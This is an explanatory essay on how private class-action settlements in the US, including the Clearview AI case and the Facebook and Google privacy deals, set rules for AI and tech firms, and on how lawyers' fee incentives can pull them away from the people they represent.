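# Whose interests shape AI rules made by private lawsuits and settlements

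## How a private lawsuit can end up setting rules for an AI system

A settlement is a contract that ends a lawsuit. The plaintiff, the person or organisation that sued, gives up legal claims, and the defendant pays money, changes what it does, or both. In the United States, settlements now set many of the limits on companies that build or use artificial intelligence. They have determined who may buy access to a search engine for faces and what a developer owes authors for pirated books. A small number of lawyers negotiate the terms in private, but those terms can govern products used by millions of people, most of whom have never heard of the case.

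Private lawsuits can set rules for AI partly because Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress lacked consensus and the president opposed regulation. In December, Smith (2026), writing with Lisa Klaassen and Kate Klonick in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, still expected the country's patchwork of AI rules to outlast the midterm elections, though a federal standard might follow. Adam Zimmerman, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Major Tech Verdicts Serve to Check Industry as Regulation Stalls* (2026), said that lawsuits have historically filled the gap left by US regulation, which is lighter than Europe's. He compared large consolidated cases to a "junior varsity Congress", meaning a second-string legislature.

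### The agency problem and the people around the table

Suppose a homeowner hires an estate agent on a 3 per cent commission. A buyer offers $400,000 today, and another month of showings would bring an offer of $410,000. Waiting would earn the owner an extra $9,700 and the agent an extra $300 for a month's work. The agent has good reason to recommend today's offer, and the owner, who does not know the market, cannot easily check the advice. This is an agency problem, the risk that someone hired or appointed to act for others serves their own interest instead, because the others cannot easily watch or replace them.

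In a class action, a few named people sue on behalf of a large group with similar claims, and the outcome binds the whole group. Class actions exist largely because many injuries are too small to sue over one at a time. The Congressional Research Service's primer *Class Action Lawsuits* (2024) explains that a class member with only a few dollars at stake has little reason to monitor the lawyers. The lawyers often cover the expenses of the case and typically earn nothing if they lose, so courts have warned that lawyers may put securing a fee ahead of getting the most for the class.

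In a class action, the court appoints lawyers, called class counsel, to represent the group. The named plaintiffs, called class representatives, owe a duty of loyalty to everyone else in the group. Those other people are absent class members, who take no part in the case and may not know that it exists. Class representatives have much less power over the lawyers than ordinary clients do. The committee that drafts the federal class action rule explained in 2003, in notes that appear beside the rule in the U.S. Code (2021), that class representatives have no unfettered right to fire class counsel and cannot order counsel to accept or reject a settlement. This limit is sound because counsel owes a duty to the class as a whole, and one stubborn representative could otherwise block a good deal for thousands of people. But it also means that the only members who follow the case closely cannot stop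 it from settling.

A private suit against Clearview AI, which copies photographs from public websites so that its customers can identify people by their faces, led to a settlement that all eight original class representatives refused. The lead lawyers replaced them with four others. Writing for the federal appeals court in Chicago, Hamilton (2026) agreed in *In re Clearview AI* that replacing so many representatives was a potential "red flag", but the court did not decide how much weight to give it.

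The defendant wants to end the dispute with as many people as possible at the lowest cost. Once the two sides agree on a settlement, both want the judge to approve it, so nobody in court argues against it unless there is an objector, a class member who asks the court to reject or change the deal. Appeals courts therefore treat the judge as effectively a fiduciary for the class, with a duty to protect its members when their own lawyers may not.

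Future users of the product and the defendant's competitors take no part in the settlement negotiation, and no one who does owes them a duty. Future users mostly fall outside the class, which usually consists of people who already have a claim, yet they will use whatever version of the product the settlement produces. Competitors can gain or lose a lot, for instance when a payment that a large company can easily afford becomes the amount a small one is expected to pay.

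### From complaint to binding rule

A class action begins when a few plaintiffs file a complaint. Some companies face several suits at once. After The New York Times reported on Clearview in January 2020, plaintiffs sued in Illinois and New York, and a judicial panel sent eleven cases to one federal judge in Illinois to handle together before trial.

The next step is certification, the judge's ruling that the suit may go forward on behalf of a group, or class. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 23 requires that the class be too large for everyone to join individually (more than 40 people is generally enough), that its members share a question of law or fact, and that its representatives have typical claims and adequately protect the class's interests. When the suit is mainly for money, the shared questions must also outweigh the individual ones, and a class action must be better than other ways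 of resolving the dispute. A tenant-scoring program that applies the same formula to every applicant gives the class a clear common question, but a chatbot holds a different conversation with each user, so its alleged victims may have to sue one by one.

The parties often settle before the judge rules on class certification, and the judge then considers certifying a class for settlement only. Class counsel have reason to settle because they may lose at trial. A defendant may settle even when the case against it is weak, because losing on the combined claims of a huge group could ruin it. A mediator, often a retired judge, carries offers between the two sides. In the Clearview case, the first round of talks failed because the company could not afford a large cash payment, and a second round in 2023 took months.

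The lawyers then ask the judge for preliminary approval. Class members get notice only after the judge finds that the court will likely be able to approve the deal and certify the class. The drafting committee wrote in 2018 that the parties should ordinarily support the request with solid information, including the benefits to the class, the expected rate of claims, the likely range of outcomes at trial and any other pending suits whose claims the deal would end.

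Class members then receive a plain-language notice by post, email or other suitable means. In a class action for money, a member who opts out gets nothing from the settlement and keeps the right to sue separately. A member who objects stays in the class and must give specific grounds. Members who do nothing also stay in the class, even if they never opened the notice. Members of a class certified only to obtain an order about the defendant's conduct generally have no right to opt out. Since 2018, nobody may pay an objector to withdraw without the court's permission, a rule meant to deter people from objecting just to be paid off.

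After a public fairness hearing, the judge grants or refuses final approval of the settlement. If the judge approves it, the release, the clause in which the plaintiffs give up their claims, takes effect. A release often covers claims that nobody brought, as long as they arise from the same facts, because most defendants, as Hamilton put it, expect to "buy peace". Objectors can still appeal. In the Clearview case, class members filed sixteen objections, and a coalition of state attorneys general filed a brief against the settlement. The trial judge approved it in March 2025. Two objectors appealed, and on 13 July 2026 the appeals court vacated the approval and sent the case back, because residents of four states were to receive five or ten times as much as other class members, and no representative had bargained solely for those other members.

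### What Rule 23(e) makes a judge find

Rule 23(e) governs the approval of class settlements in federal court. The judge must hold a hearing and find the settlement "fair, reasonable, and adequate". Under the 2018 amendment, the judge has to consider whether:

- the class representatives and class counsel have adequately represented the class;
- the two sides negotiated at arm's length;
- the relief for the class is adequate, given the costs, risks and delay of trial and appeal, the effectiveness of the method for distributing the relief, the terms and timing of the lawyers' fee, and any side agreement connected with the deal;
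- the deal treats class members equitably relative to each other.

Before 2018, each regional appeals court had its own list of factors, some with a dozen entries. The committee left those lists in place but worried that their length distracted judges from the main concerns. The trial judge in the Clearview case used the older local list, and the appeals court suggested that judges in its region may now find it most helpful to work from the rule's text.

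The judge reviewing a settlement depends heavily on information from the settling parties, which can affect who benefits. In the Clearview case, part of the payment depended on the company's revenue, but the trial judge approved the deal without examining the revenue statements, which the mediator had seen. The appeals court said that the trial judge must be informed directly about the company's finances if a similar deal comes back to court.

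The other limit is that every item on the list concerns the class, so the judge does not have to consider how the settlement will affect people outside it. The Clearview objectors complained that the deal tied class members' payments to the growth of the practice the suit had challenged. Hamilton called such criticisms thoughtful but found the legal claims behind them weak, and wrote that the political branches should weigh the dangers of face search against its use in solving crimes. A judge who follows the rule faithfully can therefore approve a settlement that benefits the class but harms the public.

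### Four routes, four kinds of scrutiny

Court approval is specific to class actions. Disputes over AI systems can also settle in other ways, which differ mainly in who can block a deal and who can read it.

| Route | Who bargains | Who must approve | Are the terms public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class action | Class counsel and the defendant | A judge, after notice and a hearing | Yes, though parts of a side agreement may stay confidential |
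| Individual injury suit | The injured person or family, and the defendant | Normally only the two sides | Usually not |
| Suit between companies | The two companies | Normally only the two companies | Only what they choose or have to disclose |
| Suit by an attorney general | A state's chief law officer and the defendant | The attorney general, and a judge if the deal becomes a court order | Usually |

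In the two private routes without a class, the court does little more than close the case. Under the federal rule on dismissals, whose text appears in Crushendo's *FRCP 41 Dismissal of actions*, a plaintiff can end a case without a court order by filing a stipulation signed by all parties who have appeared. The stipulation need not reveal who paid what or whether the defendant promised to change its product, so outsiders learn the least from these routes. The main exception to the court's limited role is the settlement of a child's claim, which many states require a judge to approve, though even then the amount may stay sealed. The agency problem is milder here, because one client with a serious injury, or a company with its own legal department, can watch a lawyer far better than the members of a large class can.

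A state attorney general, who is usually elected, represents the state's public and does not need a court to certify a class. Individual residents cannot opt out of the state's case. Some settlements remain simple agreements, while in others a judge enters the terms as a consent judgment, a court order that the court can punish parties for violating. If the settlement is bad, voters' main remedy is the next election.

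### Three ways a settlement regulates

The simplest way for a lawsuit to set rules is through a conduct term, a clause that requires the defendant to do something or stop doing it. In April 2026 the game platform Roblox, facing suits over sexual predators on its service, agreed with Nevada's attorney general to check the age of all users and pay for a police liaison post. Similar deals with Alabama and West Virginia soon followed. According to Megan Iorio, a lawyer at the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center, quoted in Bloomberg Law, such terms appeal to people who want regulation because they can achieve the same changes as a statute, and a company can hardly challenge in court what it has agreed to. That should worry sceptics, since a settlement might impose rules that no legislature could lawfully pass.

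Settlement payments also regulate companies by putting a price on an activity. An Illinois law on biometric data, such as measurements of a face, sets damages at $1,000 for careless violations and $5,000 for reckless or deliberate ones, but companies that settle pay what plaintiffs' lawyers will accept instead. Facebook settled for $650 million, Google for $100 million, TikTok for $92 million and Snap for $35 million. The trial judge in the Clearview case used those settlements to decide whether an estimated $51.75 million was enough, and the appeals court found the sum in line with them after allowing for the defendants' resources and the size of the classes. Each settlement thus becomes evidence of the going rate for the next. A company planning a similar product can budget for that amount, and if it expects profits to exceed it, the settlement works rather like a licence fee.

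A settlement also leaves open whether the defendant broke the law and gives later courts no precedent to follow. Outside Illinois, much of the law on building a face database from public photographs was unclear when the Clearview parties settled. The trial judge called the claims under California, New York and Virginia law "novel and untested". A trial might have begun to test them, but the settlement would have released the claims of nearly everyone in the country whose face is in the database, leaving few people able to raise the legal question again. Clearview risked losing its business in a ruling, and class counsel risked going unpaid for years of work, so both had reason to avoid one. A rival deciding whether to copy photographs itself had more use for an answer. Legislatures can still settle the question, and Hamilton read the Clearview release as apparently leaving people free to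 sue under privacy laws that states pass later.

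## How lawyers' pay pulls them away from the people they represent

A judge, not the class, sets the lawyers' fee at the end of a class action, usually as a share of the money recovered or according to the hours worked. Both methods can make it profitable for a lawyer to accept a settlement that a well-informed client would refuse.

### The lawyer as entrepreneur

Most later writers build on Coffee (1987), *Rethinking the Class Action*, which described the plaintiffs' lawyer in a large class action as an "independent entrepreneur" more than an agent of the client. Coffee compared class members with shareholders, who are also too scattered to supervise the people working for them. Shareholders can read published accounts, sell their shares, and pay managers partly in stock so that both gain together. Class members have no share price to look at and would need legal training to judge a settlement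 offer.

Lawyers often prepare a case before looking for a client. Coffee's extreme example was Harry Lewis, a retired attorney who had filed nearly 100 shareholder suits in one Manhattan court since 1971. A lawyer who works this way most needs to impress the judge, who may care more about clearing a crowded docket than about a larger recovery.

In *The Plaintiffs’ Attorney’s Role in Class Action and Derivative Litigation*, a 1991 article later reprinted in part, Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller (1997) wrote that lawyers whom no client monitors "operate largely according to their own self-interest", within limits set by bar discipline, judges and the lawyers' own ethics. The theory predicts how people tend to act under a given set of rewards, and plenty of lawyers serve their clients better than it predicts.

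### What a percentage fee rewards

Let *f* be the lawyers' percentage fee, *S* the sum recovered and *C* the further time and money the lawyers must spend to recover it. The lawyers gain *fS − C*, and the class receives *(1 − f)S*. *C* excludes money the lawyers have already spent, because they cannot get it back by choosing differently now.

Suppose a company offers $100 million today, and the lawyers expect a trial to bring in $150 million on average.

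| | Settle now | Go to trial |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | $100m | $150m (expected) |
| Counsel's further cost | $2m | $20m |
| Counsel's fee at 25 per cent | $25m | $37.5m |
| Counsel's net gain | $23m | $17.5m |
| Class's share | $75m | $112.5m |

Settling leaves the lawyers $5.5 million better off than a trial would, and the class $37.5 million worse off. A trial leaves the lawyers better off only if their percentage of the extra recovery exceeds the extra cost. With an extra cost of $18 million and a 25 per cent fee, a trial would have to add more than $72 million to the recovery. A single client who paid the whole legal bill and kept the whole recovery would go to trial if it added anything above $18 million.

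The class's interests are also an imperfect guide to whether a trial is worthwhile. Its members pay none of the extra $18 million directly, so on average they gain from a trial that adds only $10 million, even though it wastes money overall. A higher percentage fee brings the lawyers' choice closer to the single client's. At 50 per cent, the trial would need to add $36 million for the lawyers to break even. At 100 per cent it would need to add $18 million, but the class would get nothing.

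Risk makes settlement even more tempting. If the expected $150 million reflects an even chance of $300 million or nothing, counsel have a 50% chance of losing $20 million of their own resources. The defendant also has more reason to spend than counsel do. Coffee pointed out that a company facing a $1 million loss would rationally pay up to $999,999 to avoid it, while a lawyer expecting a $300,000 fee would stop at $299,999. In litigation over Agent Orange, a herbicide that veterans blamed for illnesses, the defendants spent about $75 million, while the plaintiffs struggled to raise $1.25 million.

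For a related reason, weak cases can settle for too much. A request for documents that costs the plaintiffs' side $10,000 may cost the company $100,000 to answer, so the company may pay to end even a poor claim. Coffee expected the plaintiffs' advantage to shrink as a case went on, because the company would already have paid for much of its defence.

Judges often lower the lawyers' percentage when the fund is very large. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, uses a benchmark of 25 per cent but tells judges to depart from it when it would give the lawyers a windfall. A huge fund may reflect the size of the class more than the quality of the lawyers' work. But a lower rate on the last dollars also weakens the lawyers' incentive to fight for them. If counsel keep 10 per cent of the next $10 million instead of 25, holding out for it earns them $1 million instead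 of $2.5 million. Coffee suggested a percentage that rises with the recovery, the opposite of what judges usually do. The choice between a falling and a rising percentage matters most for funds on the scale of the $1.5 billion in Bartz v. Anthropic.

### What an hourly fee rewards

The lodestar is the number of hours that counsel reasonably worked times a reasonable hourly rate, which the judge can scale with a multiplier. Courts use it mainly where a law makes the losing defendant pay the winner's lawyers, as in civil rights cases, and where the relief is hard to value in money. Without it, few lawyers could afford to take a case that changes a policy but wins no money.

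An hourly fee does not depend on results unless the judge adjusts it. Suppose counsel have worked 40,000 hours at $500 an hour and the case is about to go to trial. Their lodestar fee is $20 million whether the class settles for $60 million or $160 million. A trial would add 5,000 hours, so they would receive $22.5 million if they won and nothing if they lost. Even ignoring the cost of the extra hours, they would need a better than 89 per cent chance of winning to prefer the trial. Coffee predicted that lawyers paid this way would overstaff cases and delay while their hours accumulated, then settle for a low amount just before trial.

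Judges can correct for some of this by checking one method against the other. They can use the percentage to spot a fee far larger than what the class received, and the lodestar to spot an absurd hourly rate. But the check depends on honest figures. In *Preventing Class Action Sellouts*, Paldor, Procaccia and Winter draw on fee studies by Theodore Eisenberg and Geoffrey Miller to describe how courts often supplement a percentage with the lodestar. They warn that once the two sides have settled, both can present the case as more labour-intensive than it was.

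### One bill, two recipients

A defendant wants to keep its total bill down and has little interest in how the plaintiffs' side divides the money. Suppose a company would pay $40 million to end a case, with $30 million for the class and $10 million for the lawyers. It could instead offer the class $22 million and the lawyers $14 million. The company saves $4 million, the lawyers gain $4 million and the class loses $8 million. Coffee thought that such trades would usually be made through "euphemisms and code words", most easily among lawyers who meet in case after case.

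Lawyers cannot trade a smaller payment to the class for a larger fee if the judge sets the fee as a percentage of the money that actually goes to the class, because cutting that money also cuts the fee. They can make this trade when the defendant pays the fee separately, or when the judge bases the fee on the settlement's estimated value.

Two kinds of settlement clause make it easier for class lawyers to put their fees ahead of their clients' interests. In a clear-sailing clause, the defendant agrees not to oppose the lawyers' fee request up to a stated sum, which removes the objection of the party with the best information and the most money to contest it. A reversion clause returns unspent settlement money to the defendant, such as class payments that nobody claimed or fees that the judge declined to award. When it covers fees, lawyers call it a "kicker". A kicker discourages judges from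 cutting fees because the savings go to the defendant instead of the class.

A case about wireless headsets had all of these features. Plaintiffs filed 26 proposed class actions accusing Motorola, Plantronics and GN Netcom of failing to warn buyers about hearing loss from long use at high volume. Under the settlement, the companies would publish safety information, give $100,000 to four non-profit organisations and pay up to $800,000 in lawyers' fees. The nine class representatives would share up to $12,000, and the other buyers would get no money. The trial judge approved the deal and the full fee, reasoning that a smaller fee would not help the class.

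The Ninth Circuit threw out both orders. Writing for the court, Hawkins (2011), in *In re Bluetooth Headset Products Liability Litigation*, calculated that the lawyers' $800,000 was 83.2 per cent of a $962,000 package, leaving out the cost of notifying the class. The usual 25 per cent would have been $240,500. He named three warning signs that counsel may have put themselves first:

- counsel receive a disproportionate share of the settlement, or a large fee while the class gets no money;
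- a clear-sailing clause provides for fees separately from the class's money;
- fees that the judge does not award go back to the defendant instead of to the class.

None of these is forbidden, but a judge who sees them has to look more closely and explain why the fee does not betray the class, even if a mediator was involved. Class counsel argued that the suit's real purpose was the safety information. Hawkins doubted this because the complaint sought significant damages and the companies had voluntarily added warnings before the last round of talks.

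There is still a reasonable case for the deal. The trial judge had found the plaintiffs' claims not particularly strong, and a weak claim may deserve a small settlement even if the lawyers worked long hours on it. Bloomberg Law Reports' *Did Bluetooth Headsets Further Damage the Class Action Settlement Process* (2011) raised the concern that the new scrutiny could block good settlements along with bad ones. That risk is real, but the appeals court asked only for reasons and calculations, and a good settlement should hold up under that review.

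Hawkins applied the test to settlements reached before a judge certifies the class, when no court has yet examined whether the lawyers represent it properly. In Briseño v. Henderson (2021), the Ninth Circuit extended the test to settlements reached after certification, according to *Ninth Circuit*, a summary by the law firm Dechert. The court reversed approval of a deal worth almost $8 million, of which the class received less than $1 million and the lawyers $6.83 million in fees and expenses.

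Warning signs help only if judges act on them. *Judges! Stop Deferring to Class-Action Lawyers* (2013) pointed to dozens of decisions in which judges relied partly on class counsel's reputation and on counsel's opinion that the settlement was good, even though counsel had a fee at stake.

### Rival lawyers and the reverse auction

In a reverse auction, a defendant facing several class actions over the same conduct settles with whichever lawyer will accept the least. Suppose three firms have filed overlapping suits over claims worth $150 million. One will not settle for less than $100 million, and another will not settle for less than $80 million. The third, which has done little work, accepts $50 million and a fee of $12.5 million. That settlement ends the claims of the whole class, and the two firms that held out may earn nothing. Because those two firms know this in advance, they have reason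 to undercut the third.

Coffee traced the problem to the fact that no one clearly owns a class action. He compared the lawyer who discovers a violation to a prospector who has no legal claim to the find and must exploit it before others arrive. Defendants could also push the weaker individual cases to trial first and use the plaintiffs' losses as leverage.

Consolidation, as in the eleven Clearview cases, reduces the danger because one judge can put one team in charge. Coffee noted, however, that lawyers who were not chosen to lead often withdrew their clients and sued in state court. He advised judges to favour the lawyer for the claimant with the largest stake, because that claimant has the most reason to monitor the lawyer. That advice suits a price-fixing suit brought by hospitals, but a class of free-app users typically has no member with a large stake, since each lost a little privacy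 or a few dollars.

### Promises in place of money

Conduct terms weaken the link between what the class receives and what its lawyers earn. The company pays the class's money, the lawyers' fee, and the cost of complying with the terms. If the judge sets the fee as a percentage of the class's money plus the value the judge accepts for the terms, the company and the class's lawyers both benefit from terms that cost the company little but that the judge values highly. Neither the company's bill nor the lawyers' fee depends on what the terms are actually worth to the class.

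Suppose a company faces a class action because its AI assistant trains on private conversations. Ending the training would cost the company $20 million and benefit the class by $30 million. Rewriting the privacy notice would cost $1 million and benefit the class by $2 million. If an expert persuades the judge that the new notice is also worth $30 million, a 25 per cent fee would be $7.5 million for either promise. The company saves $19 million by choosing the notice, and it can afford to share some of that with the class's lawyers.

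Coffee called such deals cosmetic settlements. His examples from shareholder suits included revised disclosures, changed corporate procedures and court orders about problems that had already gone away. He predicted they would spread to mass injury cases through promises of future services "of indeterminate value". Hawkins endorsed the right test for them, judging the relief by its value to the class rather than its cost to the company. The test is hard to apply when the relief has no market price, as with the deletion of browsing data in Google's Incognito settlement.

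These calculations leave out people outside the class. If the company deletes the class's conversations but trains on those of everyone who signs up later, no one in the negotiation has to account for the harm to those new users. Counsel also have little reason to give up money for a safety feature that would protect millions of future users, because it earns them nothing extra if the judge values only what it does for the class.

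Financial reward is the most predictable influence that pulls lawyers away from their clients, but it isn't the only one. Some lawyers, especially those at campaign groups, care about the wider public, and that can pull them away too. Coffee described school desegregation suits in which some black parents preferred better-funded schools while the organisations representing them were committed to busing.

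### What the fee and claims data show

Brian Fitzpatrick, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, compared what defendants paid in class settlements with what judges awarded the lawyers. In *The Conservative Case for Class Actions* (2020), a conversation with the defence lawyer John Beisner published in Judicature, he put the lawyers' share at 15 per cent of all the money, although the average fee across settlements was 25 per cent. The overall share is lower because judges award smaller percentages in billion-dollar cases, which hold much of the money.

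Older surveys that Coffee collected found fees of 20 to 30 per cent whichever formula the court used. An unpublished 1985 study of antitrust cases found that fees averaged 20.2 per cent of the recovery in ordinary cases and 8.3 per cent in those that a judicial panel had consolidated from several districts, which were typically much larger.

These numbers show that lawyers don't keep most of the money, but not whether the settlements were large enough. In the worked example above, counsel take an ordinary 25 per cent, and the class still loses $37.5 million by settling early. To measure such a loss in a real case, a researcher would have to know what a trial would have produced.

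Fee studies also miss cases that end before there is a class settlement. Beisner cited a 2013 study by the law firm Mayer Brown that followed class actions filed in federal court in one year. Five years later, courts had dismissed 28 per cent on the merits, 28 per cent had settled for the class, 14 per cent were still pending and plaintiffs had voluntarily dropped 30 per cent. He took the dropped cases as a sign of private deals that pay the named plaintiff and the lawyer and leave everyone else with nothing. Some plaintiffs may simply have given up or sued elsewhere, so 30 per cent is better treated as an upper limit on such deals than as an estimate.

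There is better information on who collects settlement money. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, ordered seven firms that administer settlements to hand over their records. The FTC's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), the resulting staff study, covered 149 consumer settlements, 14 of which concerned privacy. It found that the overall claims rate, meaning the number of claims divided by the number of people sent a notice, was below 10 per cent. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2019) reported that the median was 9 per cent and that the average, weighted by the number of people notified, was 4 per cent.

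According to a summary on LexBlog, the median claims rate was 16 per cent when administrators sent a full packet by post and 3 per cent when they sent email. Online companies often know only a user's email address, so claims rates may be low in suits over digital products. In a separate online test, the FTC showed people emailed notices and found that only 40.5 per cent understood how to get a refund. The agency's staff cautioned that neither sample necessarily represents the country or all consumer settlements.

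A low claims rate hurts the class far more when the settlement lets the defendant keep unclaimed money, an arrangement called reversion. In a fixed common fund, as Fitzpatrick pointed out, unclaimed money usually goes to the people who did claim or to charity, not to the lawyers. Suppose a settlement with reversion offers $20 each to 10 million people, and the parties tell the judge it is worth up to $200 million. If 4 per cent claim, the company pays them $8 million. A fee of 25 per cent of the advertised value would be $50 million, more than six times what the class received.

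People may want settlement money even when few of them claim it. The campaign group Public Citizen's *Federal Trade Commission Issues Staff Report on Class Action Notices* observed that most people who receive a cheque cash it, and concluded that settlements should pay class members without a claim form wherever possible. That works when the company knows who its customers are and what they lost, but many companies do not.

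### Why the bargain may still be worth making

Fitzpatrick argued in the Federalist Society debate *Fitzpatrick v. Frank* that without class actions, companies could take small sums from people with impunity. For example, a company that took $50 from each of a million people could keep the $50 million. A lawyer who sues such a company out of self-interest may do more for the public than a loyal lawyer who cannot afford to sue.

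In *Exploding the Class Action Agency Costs Myth*, Gilles and Friedman (2006) accepted that class action lawyers put profit ahead of class members' compensation. They argued that this doesn't matter in small-claims cases, as long as the wrongdoer pays the full social cost of what it did. Fitzpatrick, in *Do Class Action Lawyers Make Too Little?*, argued that in theory lawyers could take 100 per cent of the judgment in such cases. One reason, based on the model above, is that a lawyer who keeps the whole judgment weighs a trial as a single owner of the claim would.

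David Marcus, another law professor, called the proposal intriguing but said it conflicts with current law. He wrote in *Attorneys' Fees and the Social Legitimacy of Class Actions* that the federal rule on fees cannot transfer the class's claims to its lawyers. Others question how much better a class with real control would do. Almendares (2023) argued in *The Undemocratic Class Action* that critics who want class members to govern their lawyers, as voters or shareholders govern their agents, overlook the downsides of democratic control.

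The argument rests on deterrence, but the evidence for deterrence is narrower than its advocates suggest. Fitzpatrick cited five empirical studies, one on antitrust and four on securities fraud, which found less corporate wrongdoing where the threat of class actions was greater. None concerned privacy or software. Beisner replied that lawsuits deter only where the law draws clear lines in advance, and that many class actions rest on legal theories no company could have foreseen. His objection has some force for AI products, because the law is often new and settlements leave legal questions undecided.

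Deterrence also does not excuse the trades described above. A company agrees to higher fees in exchange for weaker relief only if the trade lowers its total bill, so it pays less than the harm it caused. Gilles and Friedman themselves treated sell-out settlements and reverse auctions as real threats to deterrence. Coffee has moved some way towards their position. According to Law & Liberty's *Can the Rule of Law Afford the Private Attorney General?*, he said in a later book that he wanted to rehabilitate private enforcement, not bury it.

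Several scholars have proposed ways to remove the conflict while keeping lawyers motivated. Macey and Miller proposed auctioning the whole claim to the highest bidder at the start, so that class members are paid at once and the winner has every reason to press the case. Large claims, though, may cost more than any bidder can raise. Paldor and colleagues would instead let any lawyer cancel a settlement by paying the original lawyers their agreed fee and taking over the case. If the class ended up with $150 instead of $100, the new lawyer would receive 1.5 times their total outlay, and the defendant would pay the additional cost. This would attract challengers to settlements that shortchange the class, but not to those that harm only outsiders, because a challenger's reward depends entirely on what the class recovers. That is one reason some reformers want a public official to review settlements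 as well.

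## Privacy settlements that paid charities instead of users: Facebook and Google

The fee calculations above assume that the class's share of a settlement reaches the class, but in several large privacy cases none of it did. The lawyers collected their fee, and the rest went to universities, research centres and campaign groups. Lawyers call such payments to third parties cy pres.

### From trust law to internet privacy

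The term *cy pres* comes from the Norman French *cy près comme possible*, "as near as possible", and the idea comes from the law of charitable trusts. When a donor's purpose becomes impossible, a court can redirect the money to the nearest purpose that can still be carried out. In 1867, the highest court in Massachusetts redirected a bequest for the campaign against slavery, which the Thirteenth Amendment had just abolished, to educating freed slaves.

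In class actions, judges have used cy pres to distribute money that some class members never collect. Judge Danielle Forrest, dissenting in the Ninth Circuit's *In re Google Location History Litigation* (2026), wrote that a judge can use this money for a second payment to the members who did collect, give it to the government, return it to the defendant in exceptional cases, or give it to a charity that serves the class's interests. Richard Posner, an appeals judge in Chicago, wrote in 2004 that the purpose of cy pres was to stop a defendant "walking away from the litigation scot-free". Some judges applied the "as near as possible" standard loosely. Forrest's examples include a case over price-fixed motor racing souvenirs, in which the buyers' money went to the Make-a-Wish Foundation, and a modelling industry wage dispute, in which money went to women's organisations although nearly half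 the class were men.

Privacy suits against internet companies took the idea further by writing the charities into the deal from the start and never inviting claims. One change to a setting can affect a hundred million people, and nobody knows what the loss is worth to each of them. Even a large fund can then come to pennies per person. Netflix paid $9 million over its handling of personal information from 62 million people, or about 15 cents each before costs, which can be less than the cost of mailing a payment.

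### Facebook's Beacon and the foundation it helped to run

Facebook's Beacon programme broadcast what users did on other websites, including what they bought, in their Facebook news feeds. In 2009 the company agreed to end Beacon permanently and pay $9.5 million, according to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Lane v. Facebook* (2012). About $3 million would cover lawyers' fees, administration and payments to the class representatives. The remaining $6.5 million or so would set up a new charity, the Digital Trust Foundation, to fund work on online privacy. Reason (2013) put the lawyers' fees at $2.3 million and the class at 3.6 million people.

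A Facebook executive was to help run the foundation, and lawyers from both sides had a role in governing it. The appeals court upheld the deal 2–1. In a dissent quoted by Mondaq (2012), Judge Andrew Kleinfeld called the deal "a device for depriving victims of remedies for wrongs". He pointed out that Facebook could still revive Beacon under another name, while the class, which the parties had enlarged during negotiations, lost its right to sue.

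The full court declined to rehear the case in 2013. According to EPIC's *Court Denies Appeal in Cy Pres Matter* (2013), six judges dissented. They objected, in the Ninth Circuit's *McCall v. Facebook, Inc*, that earlier rulings had rejected charities without a substantial record of helping people with the kind of injury at issue, and that a charity that did not yet exist had no such record.

The objectors then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, as *Marek v. Lane*. The Court refused in November 2013, but Chief Justice John Roberts added a statement. In the extract printed in The UCL Practitioner's *U.S. Supreme Court denies cert. in cy pres case* (2013), he agreed with the refusal because the petition challenged the features of one particular settlement. He listed larger questions that remained open, including when, if ever, payments to charities are proper, how a judge should assess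 their fairness, and how closely a charity's work must match the class's interests. CEI's *Justices Won't Touch Facebook's $9.5M 'Beacon' Privacy Deal* noted that he also asked whether the parties may create a new entity as part of a settlement. The Court has not answered any of these questions since.

### Google's search terms: one case, two settlements

When someone clicked on a Google search result, Google passed their search terms to the website in the referrer header, a line of data that shows a site where its visitor came from. Judge Edward Davila approved the first settlement of the resulting class action in 2015. It was worth $8.5 million and covered about 129 million people. The lawyers received about $2.1 million, and six institutions shared the rest after expenses. Almost half of the money went to universities that the class's lawyers had attended. Another part went to organisations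 that Google regularly supported or that had received Google settlement money before, according to a Courthouse News report on PogoWasRight, a privacy news site.

The Ninth Circuit upheld this deal in 2017. Two objectors, Theodore Frank and Melissa Holyoak, took it to the Supreme Court, which heard the case as *Frank v. Gaos*. In 2019 the Court sent it back without ruling on cy pres so that the lower courts could first decide whether any plaintiff had standing, meaning an injury concrete enough to sue over in federal court. Only Justice Clarence Thomas addressed the payments to charities. He wrote that counsel's willingness to settle for no relief to the class while securing benefits for themselves strongly suggested that no one had adequately represented the class.

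Davila found that the plaintiffs had standing, the two sides negotiated again, and he approved the new settlement in *In re Google Referrer Header Privacy Litigation* (N.D. Cal. 2023). Google paid $23 million, and this time anyone in a class of about 193 million could file a claim. Advertisements reached an estimated 83 per cent of the class, and the administrator received 2,564,682 claims, a rate of 1.3 per cent. The lawyers received $5.75 million, a quarter of the fund and 1.85 times their lodestar. Leftover money would go to charity only if it was too little to be worth dividing again. Davila expected payments to average about $7.16. The Daily Dot reported that claimants received $7.70 and later another 11 or 12 cents, which many of them mocked online.

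Neither settlement made Google stop passing on search terms. Under the second, it only has to explain the practice on its website, and Davila remarked that class members would presumably have preferred an end to it. The second settlement did offer users more money. The fund grew from about 7 cents per class member to 12, and all of it, after costs, was open to users. Frank's challenge deserves some of the credit, but how much is unclear, because the Supreme Court never accepted his argument about charities, and after the case returned, it also regained state-law claims that Davila had earlier dismissed.

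### Street View and location history

Between 2007 and 2010, the cars that photographed streets for Google also collected emails, passwords and documents from unencrypted home Wi-Fi networks. In a settlement, Google agreed to destroy the data and pay $13 million, which went to nine privacy groups after fees and expenses, according to JURIST's *US federal appeals court rejects appeal over Google Street View class settlement* (2021) and Justia's *Joffe v. Google, Inc* (2021). Google's other promises mostly extended an assurance it had already given, according to Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Approval of Injunctive Relief and Cy Pres Settlement*.

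The Ninth Circuit upheld the Google Street View settlement in December 2021. It reasoned that paying users was impractical because people could not know whether a Street View car had driven past while their network was sending data, and checking each claim forensically would cost too much. Judge Bridget Bade wrote the ruling and a separate opinion doubting the rules she had applied. Carlton Fields' *Cy Pres Settlements in the Ninth Circuit* quotes her conclusion that "it is time we reconsider the practice of cy pres awards".

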